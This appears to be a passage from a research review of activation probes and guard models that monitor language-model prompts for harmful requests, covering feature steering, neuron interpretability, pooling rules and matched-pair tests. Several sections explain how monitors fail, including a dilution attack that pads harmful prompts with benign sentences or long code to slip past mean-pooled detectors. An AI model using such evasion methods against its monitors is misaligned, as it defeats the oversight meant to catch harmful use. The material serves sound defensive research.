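These numbers make the side effects look somewhat larger than they are. The total covers seven to nine other label values, and a push from the present to the past tense probably counts twice, since it lowers one value and raises the other. With eight other values, a selectivity of 0.25 means the average side effect is half as large as the intended effect, which is still a lot for a feature that supposedly stands for one concept. The best features had selectivities of up to 1.29, so some concepts can be steered fairly cleanly.

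Skewed training data doesn't explain the side effects. Selectivity was higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1 in four of the six comparisons. Another possible explanation is that Mueller and colleagues steered the wrong features. Earlier work had found that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output, so the team repeated the experiment with features chosen for their estimated effect on the last layer. The effects became larger, but selectivity fell slightly.

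The skew did seem to affect what the models wrote. Given "Once upon a time" and steered towards science, Gemma wrote about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. When the steering used an autoencoder trained on data that always paired science with positive sentiment, Gemma wrote about a "brave" girl with a heart condition. These are single examples, but Mueller and colleagues report that steering with autoencoders trained on such skewed data tended to change outputs in several respects at once.

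### Side effects that add up

Even if steering one feature affects many concepts, the effects of steering two features can simply add together. Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects, using strengths from a tenth of a feature's highest training value to five times that value. The sums predicted the joint effects almost perfectly, with an *R*² between 0.98 and 1.00, where 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation.

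This is compatible with low selectivity, as an example with made-up numbers shows:

| Feature steered | Change in science | Change in positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Science | +3 | +2 |
| Positive sentiment | +1 | +4 |
| Both | +4 | +6 |

Both features affect concepts other than their own, so neither is very selective. But their effects are additive, because each feature has the same effect whether or not the other is active. The bottom row is therefore exactly the sum of the two rows above it. The two benign concepts that together caused a false alarm in the previous section also had additive effects.

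If harm scores behaved like this, a researcher could measure how much each benign concept shifts the score on its own and then predict the score of any mixture.

The evidence for additivity is weaker for the shift autoencoder than for the ReLU and Top-K autoencoders. Mueller and colleagues trained the shift autoencoder on the last layer, where the probes also measured the effects. Adding two vectors to an activation changes its projection onto a direction by the sum of the two vectors' projections, so an *R*² of 1.00 is almost guaranteed. The ReLU and Top-K results are stronger evidence because the steering happened in the middle layer and its effects had to pass through half of the network, which is not linear. Even so, *R*² depends mostly on the largest effects. With strengths that differ by a factor of fifty, *R*² could stay high despite interactions that matter only when the steering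 is weak.

Steering also differs from having the model read both concepts in a text, because Mueller and colleagues changed the activation after the model had already processed the sentence up to the middle layer. When both concepts are in the text, the model computes both from the words, and they may affect each other at that stage. Sam Marks's XOR probe is evidence that this happens. The two results are compatible, because the interaction Marks found could arise before the point where Mueller and colleagues intervened.

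Their design also leaves out sentences that mix two values of the same attribute. Every sentence combines values of different attributes, such as past tense and negative sentiment, but none is both positive and negative, or both science and fantasy. A film review that praises the acting and condemns the plot couldn't be labeled. The near-perfect probe results are therefore better evidence of how probes would handle a harmful request about chemistry, in which harm and topic are separate attributes, than a long harmless report that contains one harmful paragraph. The template sentences also cover only four concepts, far fewer than a monitor would meet in ordinary text.

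### Predicting which combinations a model gets wrong

If overlap between directions causes errors, we should expect them among the concepts whose directions lie closest together. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on the language model's own mistakes. They used a model's activations for separate concepts to try to predict which combinations it would fail on.

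If only a few concepts are active at once, an ideal decoder can recover them even when their directions overlap, much as the corrected probe *h* − 0.4*b*₁ − 0.4*b*₂ removes the effect of two benign concepts. Lu and colleagues argue that real networks fall short of this ideal, and that noise does more damage when the directions are close together. For example, the corrected probe gives harmful content a score of 0.68, and its length, which determines how much random noise affects the score, is about 0.82. The ratio of signal to noise is then 0.68/0.82, or about 0.82, compared with 1 if there were no overlap. If each benign concept had a cosine of 0.6 with *h*, the ratio after correction would be only 0.53.

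Lu and colleagues summarise the overlap in one number, which should be higher for harder combinations. For each direction in a combination, they average its absolute cosines with the directions in that set, then take the highest average. For combinations of two concepts, this gives the same ranking as the absolute cosine between the two directions.

Their first test used SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice", which a model must turn into a sequence of actions. They trained small models from scratch on between 4% and 80% of the possible commands, always with 100,000 training examples. The smallest model's accuracy on new commands rose from 17% to 96% over that range. The directions for separate words were closer to perpendicular in models trained on more combinations. This agrees with Costa and Tolooshams's suggestion that training separates features mainly when they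 are active together.

In every SCAN model that got neither almost everything wrong nor almost everything right, commands with more overlap were harder, and ranking commands by overlap predicted difficulty significantly better than a random ranking. But the relationship was weak for individual commands, with correlations between overlap and a correct answer ranging from −0.28 to 0.05 across the models. Some errors had other causes. On the shortest commands, models often misread an operator, for example producing three jumps for "jump twice".

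In the second test, Lu and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B two-step questions, such as what year the author of *1984* was born. They kept only questions for which the model could answer each step separately, so that any failure came from combining the steps. They took one activation from each single-step question and computed the overlap between the two. When they grouped the questions by overlap, the model tended to be less accurate on groups with more overlap, with a correlation of −0.855. Grouping averages away most of the variation between individual questions, so this doesn't mean that overlap predicts the answer to a given question nearly as well.

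In the third test, the same model recalled facts in different languages, so it had to combine a fact with a language. Lu and colleagues represented the fact by the model's activation for the English question, and the language by a set of directions estimated from 8,000 texts. Within each language, the model was more likely to fail on questions where the two overlapped more, and ranking questions by overlap identified failures better than chance in every language tested. Comparing questions within each language matters because the model knows some languages much better than others, and with all the languages pooled, the measure might have done well just by separating the familiar ones from the rest.

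Two choices in the method affect how useful it would be in practice. Activations from similar prompts cluster together, and the raw angles between them mostly reflect the type of prompt, so Lu and colleagues first subtracted each cluster's average. As with the pain directions in *The Pain Axis*, how close two concepts are depends on what the researcher subtracts. Lu and colleagues also chose which layer to use by checking the predictions on 10% of the data, so setting up the method requires answers to some of the combined questions, although predicting the rest does not.

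Models and probes can make different mistakes. A model may fail to combine two facts that a probe could read easily, and a probe trained on pure classes can misread a mixture that the model handles well. The measure is still an easy way to choose test cases. Someone evaluating a harm probe could rank benign topics by their overlap with the harm direction and write mixed prompts for the closest ones first. If the correlations are as weak as those for individual SCAN commands, the ranking is better suited to finding difficult mixtures than to showing that the others are easy.

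### What individual neurons contribute

Sparse autoencoder features come from a second network, so the autoencoder may cause some of their side effects. In late 2026, several researchers argued for going back to the language model's own neurons. Each layer has thousands of them in a block called the MLP. A neuron computes one number from the current activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that the model passes from layer to layer.

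Interpretability researchers had largely given up on neurons because many neurons respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the best-known case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both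 cases.

This is the strongest evidence against the view that networks mix concepts arbitrarily, but it concerns the neuron's output. A monitor reads the neuron's activity, which here would give the same signal for password cracking and Bible study. A researcher who compared hacking prompts with ordinary requests might well conclude that this is a hacking neuron. The comparison would reveal the mistake only if the ordinary requests happened to include someone called John.

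Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent something related to the fact. Similarly, concepts in Mueller and colleagues' autoencoders were spread over many features, even though the features were mostly about one concept each.

A neuron can also need more than one description. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) traced which parts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, drive each neuron and which parts use its output. They grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Others had a few, and some were mixed. One neuron, for instance, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. A researcher who names a neuron after the examples that activate it most can easily miss a rare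 mode like this.

Most of a neuron's influence came from its strongest responses. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in one set of neurons, the model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. They also wrote a description of each neuron and gave it to a judge model, which predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. But the comparison passages were random text, so this was another test on clearly separated classes. It doesn't show how well the descriptions would work on passages that are close to the neuron's subject or combine it with another.

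Cammarata goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early image model in which researchers first studied mixed neurons. Architecture changes unrelated to interpretability made 99% to 100% of the neurons in the model's last layer easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that networks in general are built from legible parts.

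In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects concepts to share dimensions in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the residual stream has a much greater need for compression. This is an opinion backed by work on toy models, but it would explain how neurons can keep concepts fairly separate while directions in the residual stream overlap. Even if it is right, the consequences for probes are limited, because most probes read the residual stream and not the neurons.

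Even if each neuron represented only one concept, *h* and *b* would still cancel in the probe's score. If one neuron adds only *h* and another adds only *b*, the residual stream contains *h* + *b*, and a probe trained on pure classes gives it a score of 0. To avoid this, a monitor would have to read the neurons separately or use a probe trained on inputs with each concept alone and inputs with both.

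In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as detectors. They selected the neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without labelled training examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled data. If the training examples include other text that activates a classifier's best neurons, such as the Gospel of John, the classifier can learn to give that text negative weight.

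## What happens when a short harmful passage sits in a long benign prompt?

In the examples so far, harmful and benign content were mixed in the same activation. In a long prompt, they are mostly at different tokens. If a user pastes in a 50-page report and adds one harmful request, the report takes up tens of thousands of tokens and the request a few dozen. Even if a probe scores every token correctly, the monitor still has to combine the scores into a single decision, and it can miss the request when it does.

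### Five pooling rules

Suppose a linear probe gives each token in a 50-token harmful passage a score of 4 and each benign token a score of −1. The monitor flags a prompt if its pooled score is above 0.

The simplest rule is the mean. In a 100-token prompt it gives (50 × 4 − 50 × 1) / 100 = 1.5, so the monitor flags the prompt. In a 10,000-token prompt, the same passage gives (50 × 4 − 9,950 × 1) / 10,000 = −0.975, and the monitor misses it. The mean reaches 0 at 250 tokens, which is less than a page of text. (With a linear probe, it makes no difference whether the monitor averages the scores or averages the activations and scores the result.)

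The maximum keeps only the highest score, so it stays at 4 however long the prompt is. But a single benign token with an unusually high score causes a false alarm.

An exponential moving average (EMA) is a compromise between the two. It updates a running value *m* after every token:

*m*ₜ = *α* × *s*ₜ + (1 − *α*) × *m*ₜ₋₁,

where *s*ₜ is the score of the current token. With *α* = 0.5, each new value is halfway between the old value and the new score. After a long benign stretch, the running value is −1. It rises to 1.5 at the first harmful token, 2.75 at the second and 3.84 at the fifth. The monitor then takes the highest value reached anywhere in the prompt. This version has a very short memory, since the last four tokens carry about 94% of the weight.

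A rolling-window monitor similarly averages the probe's scores over every run of, say, ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. McKenzie and colleagues believe they were the first to use this rule for activation probes.

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. It gives each token a harm score and an attention score, then weights each harm score in proportion to the exponential of the attention score, a formula called softmax. If a harmful token's attention score is 5 higher than a benign token's, the harmful token counts about 148 times as much (*e*⁵ ≈ 148), but thousands of benign tokens can still outweigh it.

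The table shows what each rule does with the 50-token passage in prompts of different lengths. The last column is for a harmless prompt in which one stray token has the scores of a harmful token.

| Pooling rule | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens | Harmless, 10,000 tokens, one stray token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | −0.975 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 3.97 | 1.14 | −0.96 | −0.93 |
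| EMA, then maximum | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Ten-token window, then maximum | 4 | 4 | 4 | −0.5 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Only the ten-token window gives the right result in every column, partly because these inputs suit it. The harmful tokens are adjacent and the stray token is alone. The window would miss a harmful passage of one or two tokens, and it would raise a false alarm on a benign phrase with three suspicious tokens in a row.

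The decline in the attention row is unavoidable if prompts can grow without limit. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that when attention scores stay within fixed bounds, the weight of every token shrinks towards zero as the number of tokens grows. The bounds limit how much more weight one token can get than another, so enough benign tokens will always outweigh a fixed number of harmful ones. The proof doesn't imply failure at any particular length, because a probe with a larger gap between its attention scores can handle longer prompts.

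Schwarz's rule takes the maximum of each activation component over all tokens and scores the resulting vector, which can give a different result from taking the maximum token score. With the direction (0.6, −0.8) from the earlier example, a token at (5, 2) scores 1.4 and a token at (2, 6) scores −3.6, so the maximum token score is 1.4. Schwarz's rule combines the largest components into (5, 6), which scores −1.8. A benign token can therefore prevent the rule from detecting a harmful one, even though the rule involves no averaging.

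### Why the maximum causes more false alarms on long prompts

Every extra window of benign text is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose each window has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold. If the windows are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* windows does so is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ.

If each window of a benign prompt independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 1% for 1,000 windows and 63% for 100,000. A monitor with a tolerable false positive rate on short prompts could therefore flag most long benign ones.

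Real windows are not independent. Neighbouring windows overlap, and a document that triggers one false alarm is likely to trigger several, so the chance of a false alarm per prompt should be lower than 63%. It still rises with the number of windows. To bring that chance back to 1% with 100,000 independent windows, the monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 10 million per window. That requires a higher threshold, which makes the monitor miss more of the weaker harmful passages.

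With the mean, the threshold has to go down instead of up as benign text is added. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes an attack that adds benign sentences to a harmful prompt to get it past a mean-pooled detector. The attack succeeded 2.5% of the time with two added sentences, 19% with four, 67% with six and 90% with eight. The harmful prompts' average harm score fell from 7.86 to −3.8, but benign prompts averaged −23.69, so a lower threshold would still have separated the two groups.

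The paper argues that lowering the threshold is a more robust fix than it looks. Adding filler can't pull the mean below the filler's own average score, which is above a threshold set on benign prompts, so an attacker would need filler that scores as unusually harmless. But if ordinary filler scores above the new threshold, a harmless prompt made of it would probably set off the monitor too, unless the filler scores high only because it follows a harmful request.

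The paper's other fix is to weight text by its harmfulness score, so that benign padding barely affects the pooled score. With this weighting, the pooled score stayed at 57 with up to 256 added sentences, far above the threshold of 6, and the false positive rate didn't change.

### Harmful requests in a million tokens of code

Kramár and colleagues tested probes on much longer prompts. The probes use one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long.

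To make a long prompt, the researchers started from a short request and had Gemini recall several related GitHub repositories. They then filled the prompt with code from the permissively licensed ones, almost up to the model's limit of about a million tokens. In the benign prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens, an ordinary coding request came before or after the code. In the attack prompts, a harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

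Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold on short prompts, giving false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. They then used the same threshold on the long prompts.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, EMA then maximum | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
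| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention in rolling windows (selected probe) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |

The mean probe worked reasonably well on short attacks but missed nearly all the long ones, as expected when scores are averaged over the whole prompt. If a 50-token request sits among 900,000 tokens that each score −1, each harmful token would need a score of about 18,000 to bring the mean above 0. Lowering the threshold would hardly help. If the harmful tokens score 4 each, the request raises the mean by less than 0.0003, and ordinary differences between codebases are almost certainly larger than that.

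The attention probe missed fewer short attacks than the mean, EMA and MultiMax probes did, but it missed 88% of the long ones. (The paper's text describes the problem as too many false alarms on long prompts, but the results show the opposite.) On nine public datasets with training and test examples from the same source, the attention probe had the highest median AUROC of all the designs, 0.983. A researcher relying on such tests would have picked a probe that fails on long prompts.

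MultiMax replaces the attention probe's weighted average with a maximum. The probe has several heads, each with its own direction, and adds up the highest score that each head gives to any token. With 10 heads, it missed almost no long attacks but flagged 7.76% of the long benign prompts. That rate was 82.14% with 20 heads, although results for MultiMax probes varied a lot between training runs.

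The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments computes an attention-weighted average within each rolling window of ten tokens and takes the highest. Benign tokens outside that window can't dilute the result, and a single stray token has less influence than it would under a plain maximum. The probe missed 3.03% of the long attacks and had a false alarm rate of 1.23%.

These percentages come from fairly small test sets. The miss rates are consistent with a set of 231 long attacks, of which MultiMax missed one and the selected probe missed seven. The percentages also depend on how Kramár and colleagues weighted missed attacks against false alarms. When they gave missed attacks a fifth of their original weight, the mean probe missed every long attack, while the selected probe missed 9.96% of them and raised false alarms on 0.37% of the long benign prompts.

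Training on long prompts also fixed the attention probe. Its miss rate fell from 87.88% to 1.34%, with 1.17% false alarms. But activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't all fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe, so the software has to keep moving data in and out. Training cost 22 times as much as on short prompts. Changing the pooling rule gave similar results without this cost. (Kramár and colleagues also send uncertain cases to a language model, which a later section covers.)

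Several probes missed fewer long attacks than short ones. When a probe takes the maximum score across a prompt, extra text can only raise the result, so the surrounding code may have set off the monitor in some of the long attacks. False alarms at the rate seen on benign prompts would explain only a small part of the difference. But the researchers chose repositories related to each request, and code related to a harmful request may score higher than the code in the benign prompts. The long attacks also came from a separate set of requests, which may have been easier to detect.

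### Moving averages at Anthropic

The EMA probe in the table follows a design from the AI company Anthropic. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for low-compute ways to detect prompts that ask for help with biological weapons. They trained linear probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, and tested them on new attacks and realistic harmless requests.

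They also say the mean fails on long inputs because the dangerous part may be a tiny fraction of the text. They train their EMA probe the same way as the mean probe and change only the pooling at test time. The EMA probe first converts each token's score to a value between 0 and 1, which limits the influence of any extreme score. It then applies the moving average with *α* = 0.5 and takes the maximum. In the worked example, the conversion would turn 4 into 0.98 and −1 into 0.27.

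The researchers compared the probes with separate language models of different sizes, trained for the same task. They scored both with a version of AUROC that emphasizes false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The mean probe did worse than the smallest of these models, which costs about 0.6% as much to run as the model that the monitor protects. The EMA probe did better than a model that costs about 2% as much and worse than one that costs about 9% as much.

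This is good evidence that pooling matters, since the two probes differ in little else. It is weaker evidence about length, because the reported scores combine prompts of all lengths. Google's test provides the missing evidence about length and also shows a drawback of the EMA probe. The probe averages over about four tokens, which is close to taking the maximum, and it raised false alarms 13.55% of the time on prompts of around 900,000 tokens. It also flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, compared with 8.20% for the mean probe.

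Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tried avoiding pooling by adding a question at the end of the prompt, asking whether the text contained harmful biological information, and training a probe on the last token. The language model then has to gather the relevant information at that token. This probe was about as accurate as the EMA probe, but the extra text raised its compute to about 3% of the protected model's, compared with roughly 0.1% for the EMA probe.

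*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic design, does some of the smoothing during training. It averages the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one token with a misleadingly high score can't make a whole conversation look harmful. In use, the probe instead takes an exponential moving average (EMA), which requires storing only one number between tokens.

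They also changed how much each position counts in training. Each label applies to a whole conversation, but the probe has to score the conversation while it is still in progress. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 50%, because it is labelled harmful in one case and harmless in the other. The new method gives more weight to positions that the probe already scores as harmful, so the shared paragraph has little effect.

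Smoothing and reweighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and combining them reduced it the most. But the researchers cut the test conversations off at 20,000 tokens for this comparison, so the results don't show how the probe would handle prompts as long as Google's.

### Language models also miss diluted text

A monitor could instead use a language model to judge the whole prompt. This requires no explicit pooling rule, but the model can still miss short harmful passages. On the code prompts from Google's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.58% of the short attacks and 6.06% of the long ones, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.01% and 13.42%. The smaller Flash Lite missed 11.37% of the short attacks but 55.41% of the long ones.

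In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) studied dilution in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They mixed toxic, offensive and hateful sentences from existing datasets with harmless ones, gave the model the sentences as a numbered list, and asked it to return the numbers of the harmful ones. They ran 128 trials per setting, each with a different random sample.

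When the researchers added harmless sentences and kept the number of harmful ones fixed, the models found fewer of the harmful sentences, and a larger share of the sentences they flagged were harmless. Part of the increase in that share would occur even if the models judged each sentence as before, because a longer list contains more harmless sentences to flag by mistake. Having more harmless sentences to flag can't explain why the models missed more of the harmful ones.

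When the models judged sentences one at a time, they flagged too many. Llama 3 caught 98% of the toxic sentences in one dataset, but it flagged 37% of all sentences when only 11% were toxic. When given a list, the models flagged roughly the right number of sentences but often the wrong ones. They may therefore have missed some toxic sentences in the list because they were more cautious about flagging, not because they failed to notice them.

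Llama 3 also found harmful sentences most reliably in the first third of the list and least reliably in the last third. The lists were random collections of unrelated sentences, so results could differ when a harmful sentence interrupts a real, coherent document.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. They placed harmful passages from 17 existing benchmarks in Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Across 15 configurations of these models, the share of harmful inputs caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest texts. The share fell from 66% to 15% for Llama Guard 3 and from 84% to 69% for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, the most robust model. Accuracy on safe texts barely changed on average.

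The drop could have come from the length of the texts or from the smaller share of harmful content. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues made a second set of long texts by repeating the harmful passage to fill the required length. Detection on these texts fell from 85.41% to 67.50%, a drop of about 18 points, compared with 51 points when Wikipedia text filled the space. Most of the decline therefore came from dilution, though length also had an effect.

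They also looked inside six of the models at the token where each model makes its decision. As the texts grew longer, the share of that token's attention on the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level, and the model's preference for "unsafe" over "safe" weakened. Neither change appeared consistently in the texts that repeated the harmful passage.

Removing everything except the harmful passage raised detection in these models from 47.8% to 70.2%. Keeping the same amount of random filler instead lowered detection to 24.0%, so the improvement didn't come simply from shortening the input. Increasing attention to the passage in selected parts of the model raised detection by at most 6.4 points.

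### Averaging, weaker signals and unfamiliar length

A detector can miss a short harmful passage in a long prompt because pooling averages the passage's scores with those of the benign text, because the benign text weakens the harmful signal in the activations, or because the detector wasn't trained on such long inputs. More than one of these causes can apply at once, and the evidence distinguishes them better for some detectors than for others.

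Averaging is clearly the main reason mean-pooled linear probes miss short harmful passages in long prompts. In Google's test, switching from the mean to an exponential moving average reduced the share of long attacks missed from 99.13% to 1.73%, with both probes trained on short prompts by the same method. If long text had erased the harmful signal from the activations, a different pooling rule couldn't have recovered it. The moving-average probe's higher false alarm rate weakens this argument a little, since a probe that flags more prompts catches more attacks by accident. But the selected probe caught 97% of the long attacks with 1.23% false alarms, so accidental flags can't account for much of its success.

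In a causal language model, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If a harmful request comes first, a million tokens of code after it can't change the activations at the request, so any later failure to detect it from those activations must come from pooling or the threshold. If the request comes at the end, the earlier code can affect how the model represents it and may weaken the signal.

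With attention probes, the effects of averaging and unfamiliar length are hard to separate, because the probe spreads its average too widely over long prompts after learning that average from short ones. For a 50-token passage to receive 90% of the weight among 50 benign tokens, its attention scores need to be about 2.2 higher than theirs. Among 900,000 benign tokens, the gap needs to be about 12. Training only on short prompts does little to teach the probe such a large gap. Long training examples can teach it, which would explain why they helped so much.

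With a maximum in place of the average at test time, the attention probe missed none of the long attacks, which shows that it had learned something useful for long prompts. However, it also flagged 43.97% of the long benign prompts, so this test is much less convincing than the one with the selected probe.

For guard models, averaging and a weaker signal are only partly distinct, because the decision token collects information from the rest of the text through attention, which is itself a weighted average. When less attention goes to the harmful passage, the signal at the decision token is likely to weaken. A probe that reads only the last token has the same problem, and no later pooling rule can fix it.

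The tests with repeated passages in *LongGuard* show that length can also reduce detection without dilution, but they don't show why. The guard models may lack training on long inputs, or the inputs may be close to the maximum length they can process. The repetition itself may also matter, since a passage repeated hundreds of times is an unusual input. Retraining the same models on longer texts would help separate these explanations.

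Researchers could measure any weakening of the signal directly by placing the same harmful request after increasing amounts of benign text and recording the probe's score at each token of the request. Miss rates can't show a gradual decline, because with a threshold of 2, scores of 8 and 3 both count as detections.

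## Can a probe tell harmful requests from legitimate work on the same topic?

A better pooling rule can find a harmful passage in a long report, but it doesn't help when a dangerous topic and a legitimate aim appear in the same sentence. To let a security team get help analysing malware without letting an attacker get help spreading it, a monitor has to respond to what the user is asking for as well as the topic.

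### Ranking a pair and making a decision

Researchers can test a probe with matched pairs, each containing a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic with similar wording. Suppose a probe gives three pairs the scores (9, 8), (6, 5) and (3, 2), with the harmful request first. The harmful request scores higher in every pair, so the probe seems to detect the difference.

A monitor, however, scores one request at a time and compares the score with a fixed threshold. A threshold low enough to catch the harmful request that scored 3 also flags the harmless requests at 8 and 5. A threshold just above 8 flags no harmless requests but misses two of the three harmful ones. The harmful request scores higher in six of the nine pairings of a harmful and a harmless request, so the AUROC is only 0.67. No threshold brings the average of the false negative and false positive rates below 1/3.

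A probe produces scores like these if it responds strongly to the topic and weakly to the aim. Here the topics contribute 8, 5 and 2, and a harmful aim adds 1. The topic's contribution cancels out when we compare the two requests in a pair, but not when we compare requests from different pairs.

### The Entanglement Wall

Schwarz tested probes on 450 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, in four groups. Language models wrote the candidates, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled each one by hand. A request counts as harmful if fulfilling it would do harm or substantially help someone else to do it. Dangerous vocabulary alone doesn't make a request harmful. The harmless request in each pair asks for something like analysis, content moderation, research or authorised defence.

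The main probes are the difference-of-averages probes from the start of this report, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca. Schwarz fitted one for each of five models and applied it to the pairs without changing its AdvBench-based threshold. The table shows the results for the primary group of 70 pairs. The "clean" AUROC measures how well each probe separates 320 other AdvBench requests from the 250 harmless XSTest prompts.

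| Model | Clean AUROC | AUROC on pairs | Pairs in the right order | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 100% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 94% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 94% | 69% |

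At these thresholds, the probes for Llama and the two Mistral models flag nearly every request in the test. They detect dangerous topics rather than harmful requests, and would block most of the security team's work.

Another test supports the idea that topic contributes to the score. Schwarz paired each harmful request with a random harmless one from the same broad category instead of its true partner. For Llama, the harmful request scored higher in 83% of the true pairs but only 71% of the shuffled ones, which is close to the AUROC of 0.70 over all combinations of harmful and harmless requests. The probe therefore does better when two requests share a specific topic and wording, because their contribution to the score cancels out, but sharing only a broad category hardly helps. The difference between true and shuffled pairs was smaller for Qwen 2.5 32B and narrowly missed statistical significance.

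A better threshold would fix only part of the problem. Schwarz chose new thresholds on four-fifths of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The average of the two error rates was still between 23% and 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Schwarz applies the name "Entanglement Wall" only to probes that meet several conditions fixed in advance. The AUROC must be at least 0.95 on the clean data and fall by more than 0.10 on the pairs, while the ordering within pairs stays better than chance. The error with refitted thresholds must exceed 20%, and the original threshold must perform badly. Each condition must hold at the unfavourable end of a 95% confidence interval. The probes for Llama and the two Mistral models met every condition. The results for the two Qwen models were mixed, because their refitted error was 23% but the interval extended down to 17%, below the 20% cutoff. For the larger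 Qwen model, the fall in AUROC could also have been as small as 0.086. The Qwen results are weaker evidence of the same problem, though a monitor that gets 17% of such requests wrong would still be hard to use.

On the other three groups of pairs, the probes caught 84% to 100% of harmful requests and blocked 47% to 100% of harmless ones.

Subtracting averages is a crude method, so Schwarz also fitted logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers to the same activations. These classifiers made the opposite error, missing many harmful requests. With thresholds set by the same rule, they blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests in the primary group but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. The same thresholds caught 92% to 97% of new AdvBench requests, so a test on AdvBench would not have revealed the problem.

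Logistic regression ranked the requests better than the difference of averages did, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.89. With refitted thresholds, its error was below 20% for four of the five models. Some of its original error therefore came from a threshold that was too high for these requests, but finding a better one requires labelled examples of legitimate work.

### Training on matched labels

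The evidence suggests that the probes failed because their training contrast never taught them to separate harmful requests from legitimate ones, rather than because the models' activations don't distinguish the two. When Schwarz trained classifiers on the matched pairs themselves, using the three smaller models, the classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs, with an average error of 4% to 11%. They also worked on two of the other groups, with an AUROC of 0.930 to 0.982. However, the new classifiers used activations from a different token and usually a different layer, so the change in training labels may not account for the whole improvement.

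Comparisons with simple text classifiers make the result harder to interpret. A classifier based on words and two-word phrases, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, had an AUROC of 0.976 on the clean data but only 0.535 on the matched pairs, which is close to chance. The activation probes' AUROC fell much less, so they pick up something beyond vocabulary. But when Schwarz trained the word classifier on the matched pairs, its AUROC rose to 0.955, so the wording of the two requests must differ in consistent ways across pairs. In a separate analysis, adding activation-based predictions to a text classifier's predictions didn't improve the ranking.

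Some of these differences in wording may be accidents of how the language models wrote the pairs. Others may be evidence a monitor should use, since "analyse" and "deploy" describe different actions. The near-perfect results show that a classifier can recover the labels in these datasets, but not that it would recognise a legitimate purpose in wording that wasn't in its training data.

Asking one of the models directly gives better evidence that they represent the difference. Schwarz showed Qwen 2.5 32B both requests from each of 151 pairs in the other groups, in both orders, and asked which would be more harmful if fulfilled. It chose correctly 97.7% of the time. The probe on the same model's activations put 87.4% of these pairs in the right order, with an AUROC of 0.824. Choosing between two requests is easier than judging one alone, so the model's 97.7% should be compared with the probe's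 87.4% rather than its AUROC. Even on that comparison, the probe misses some of what the model can work out.

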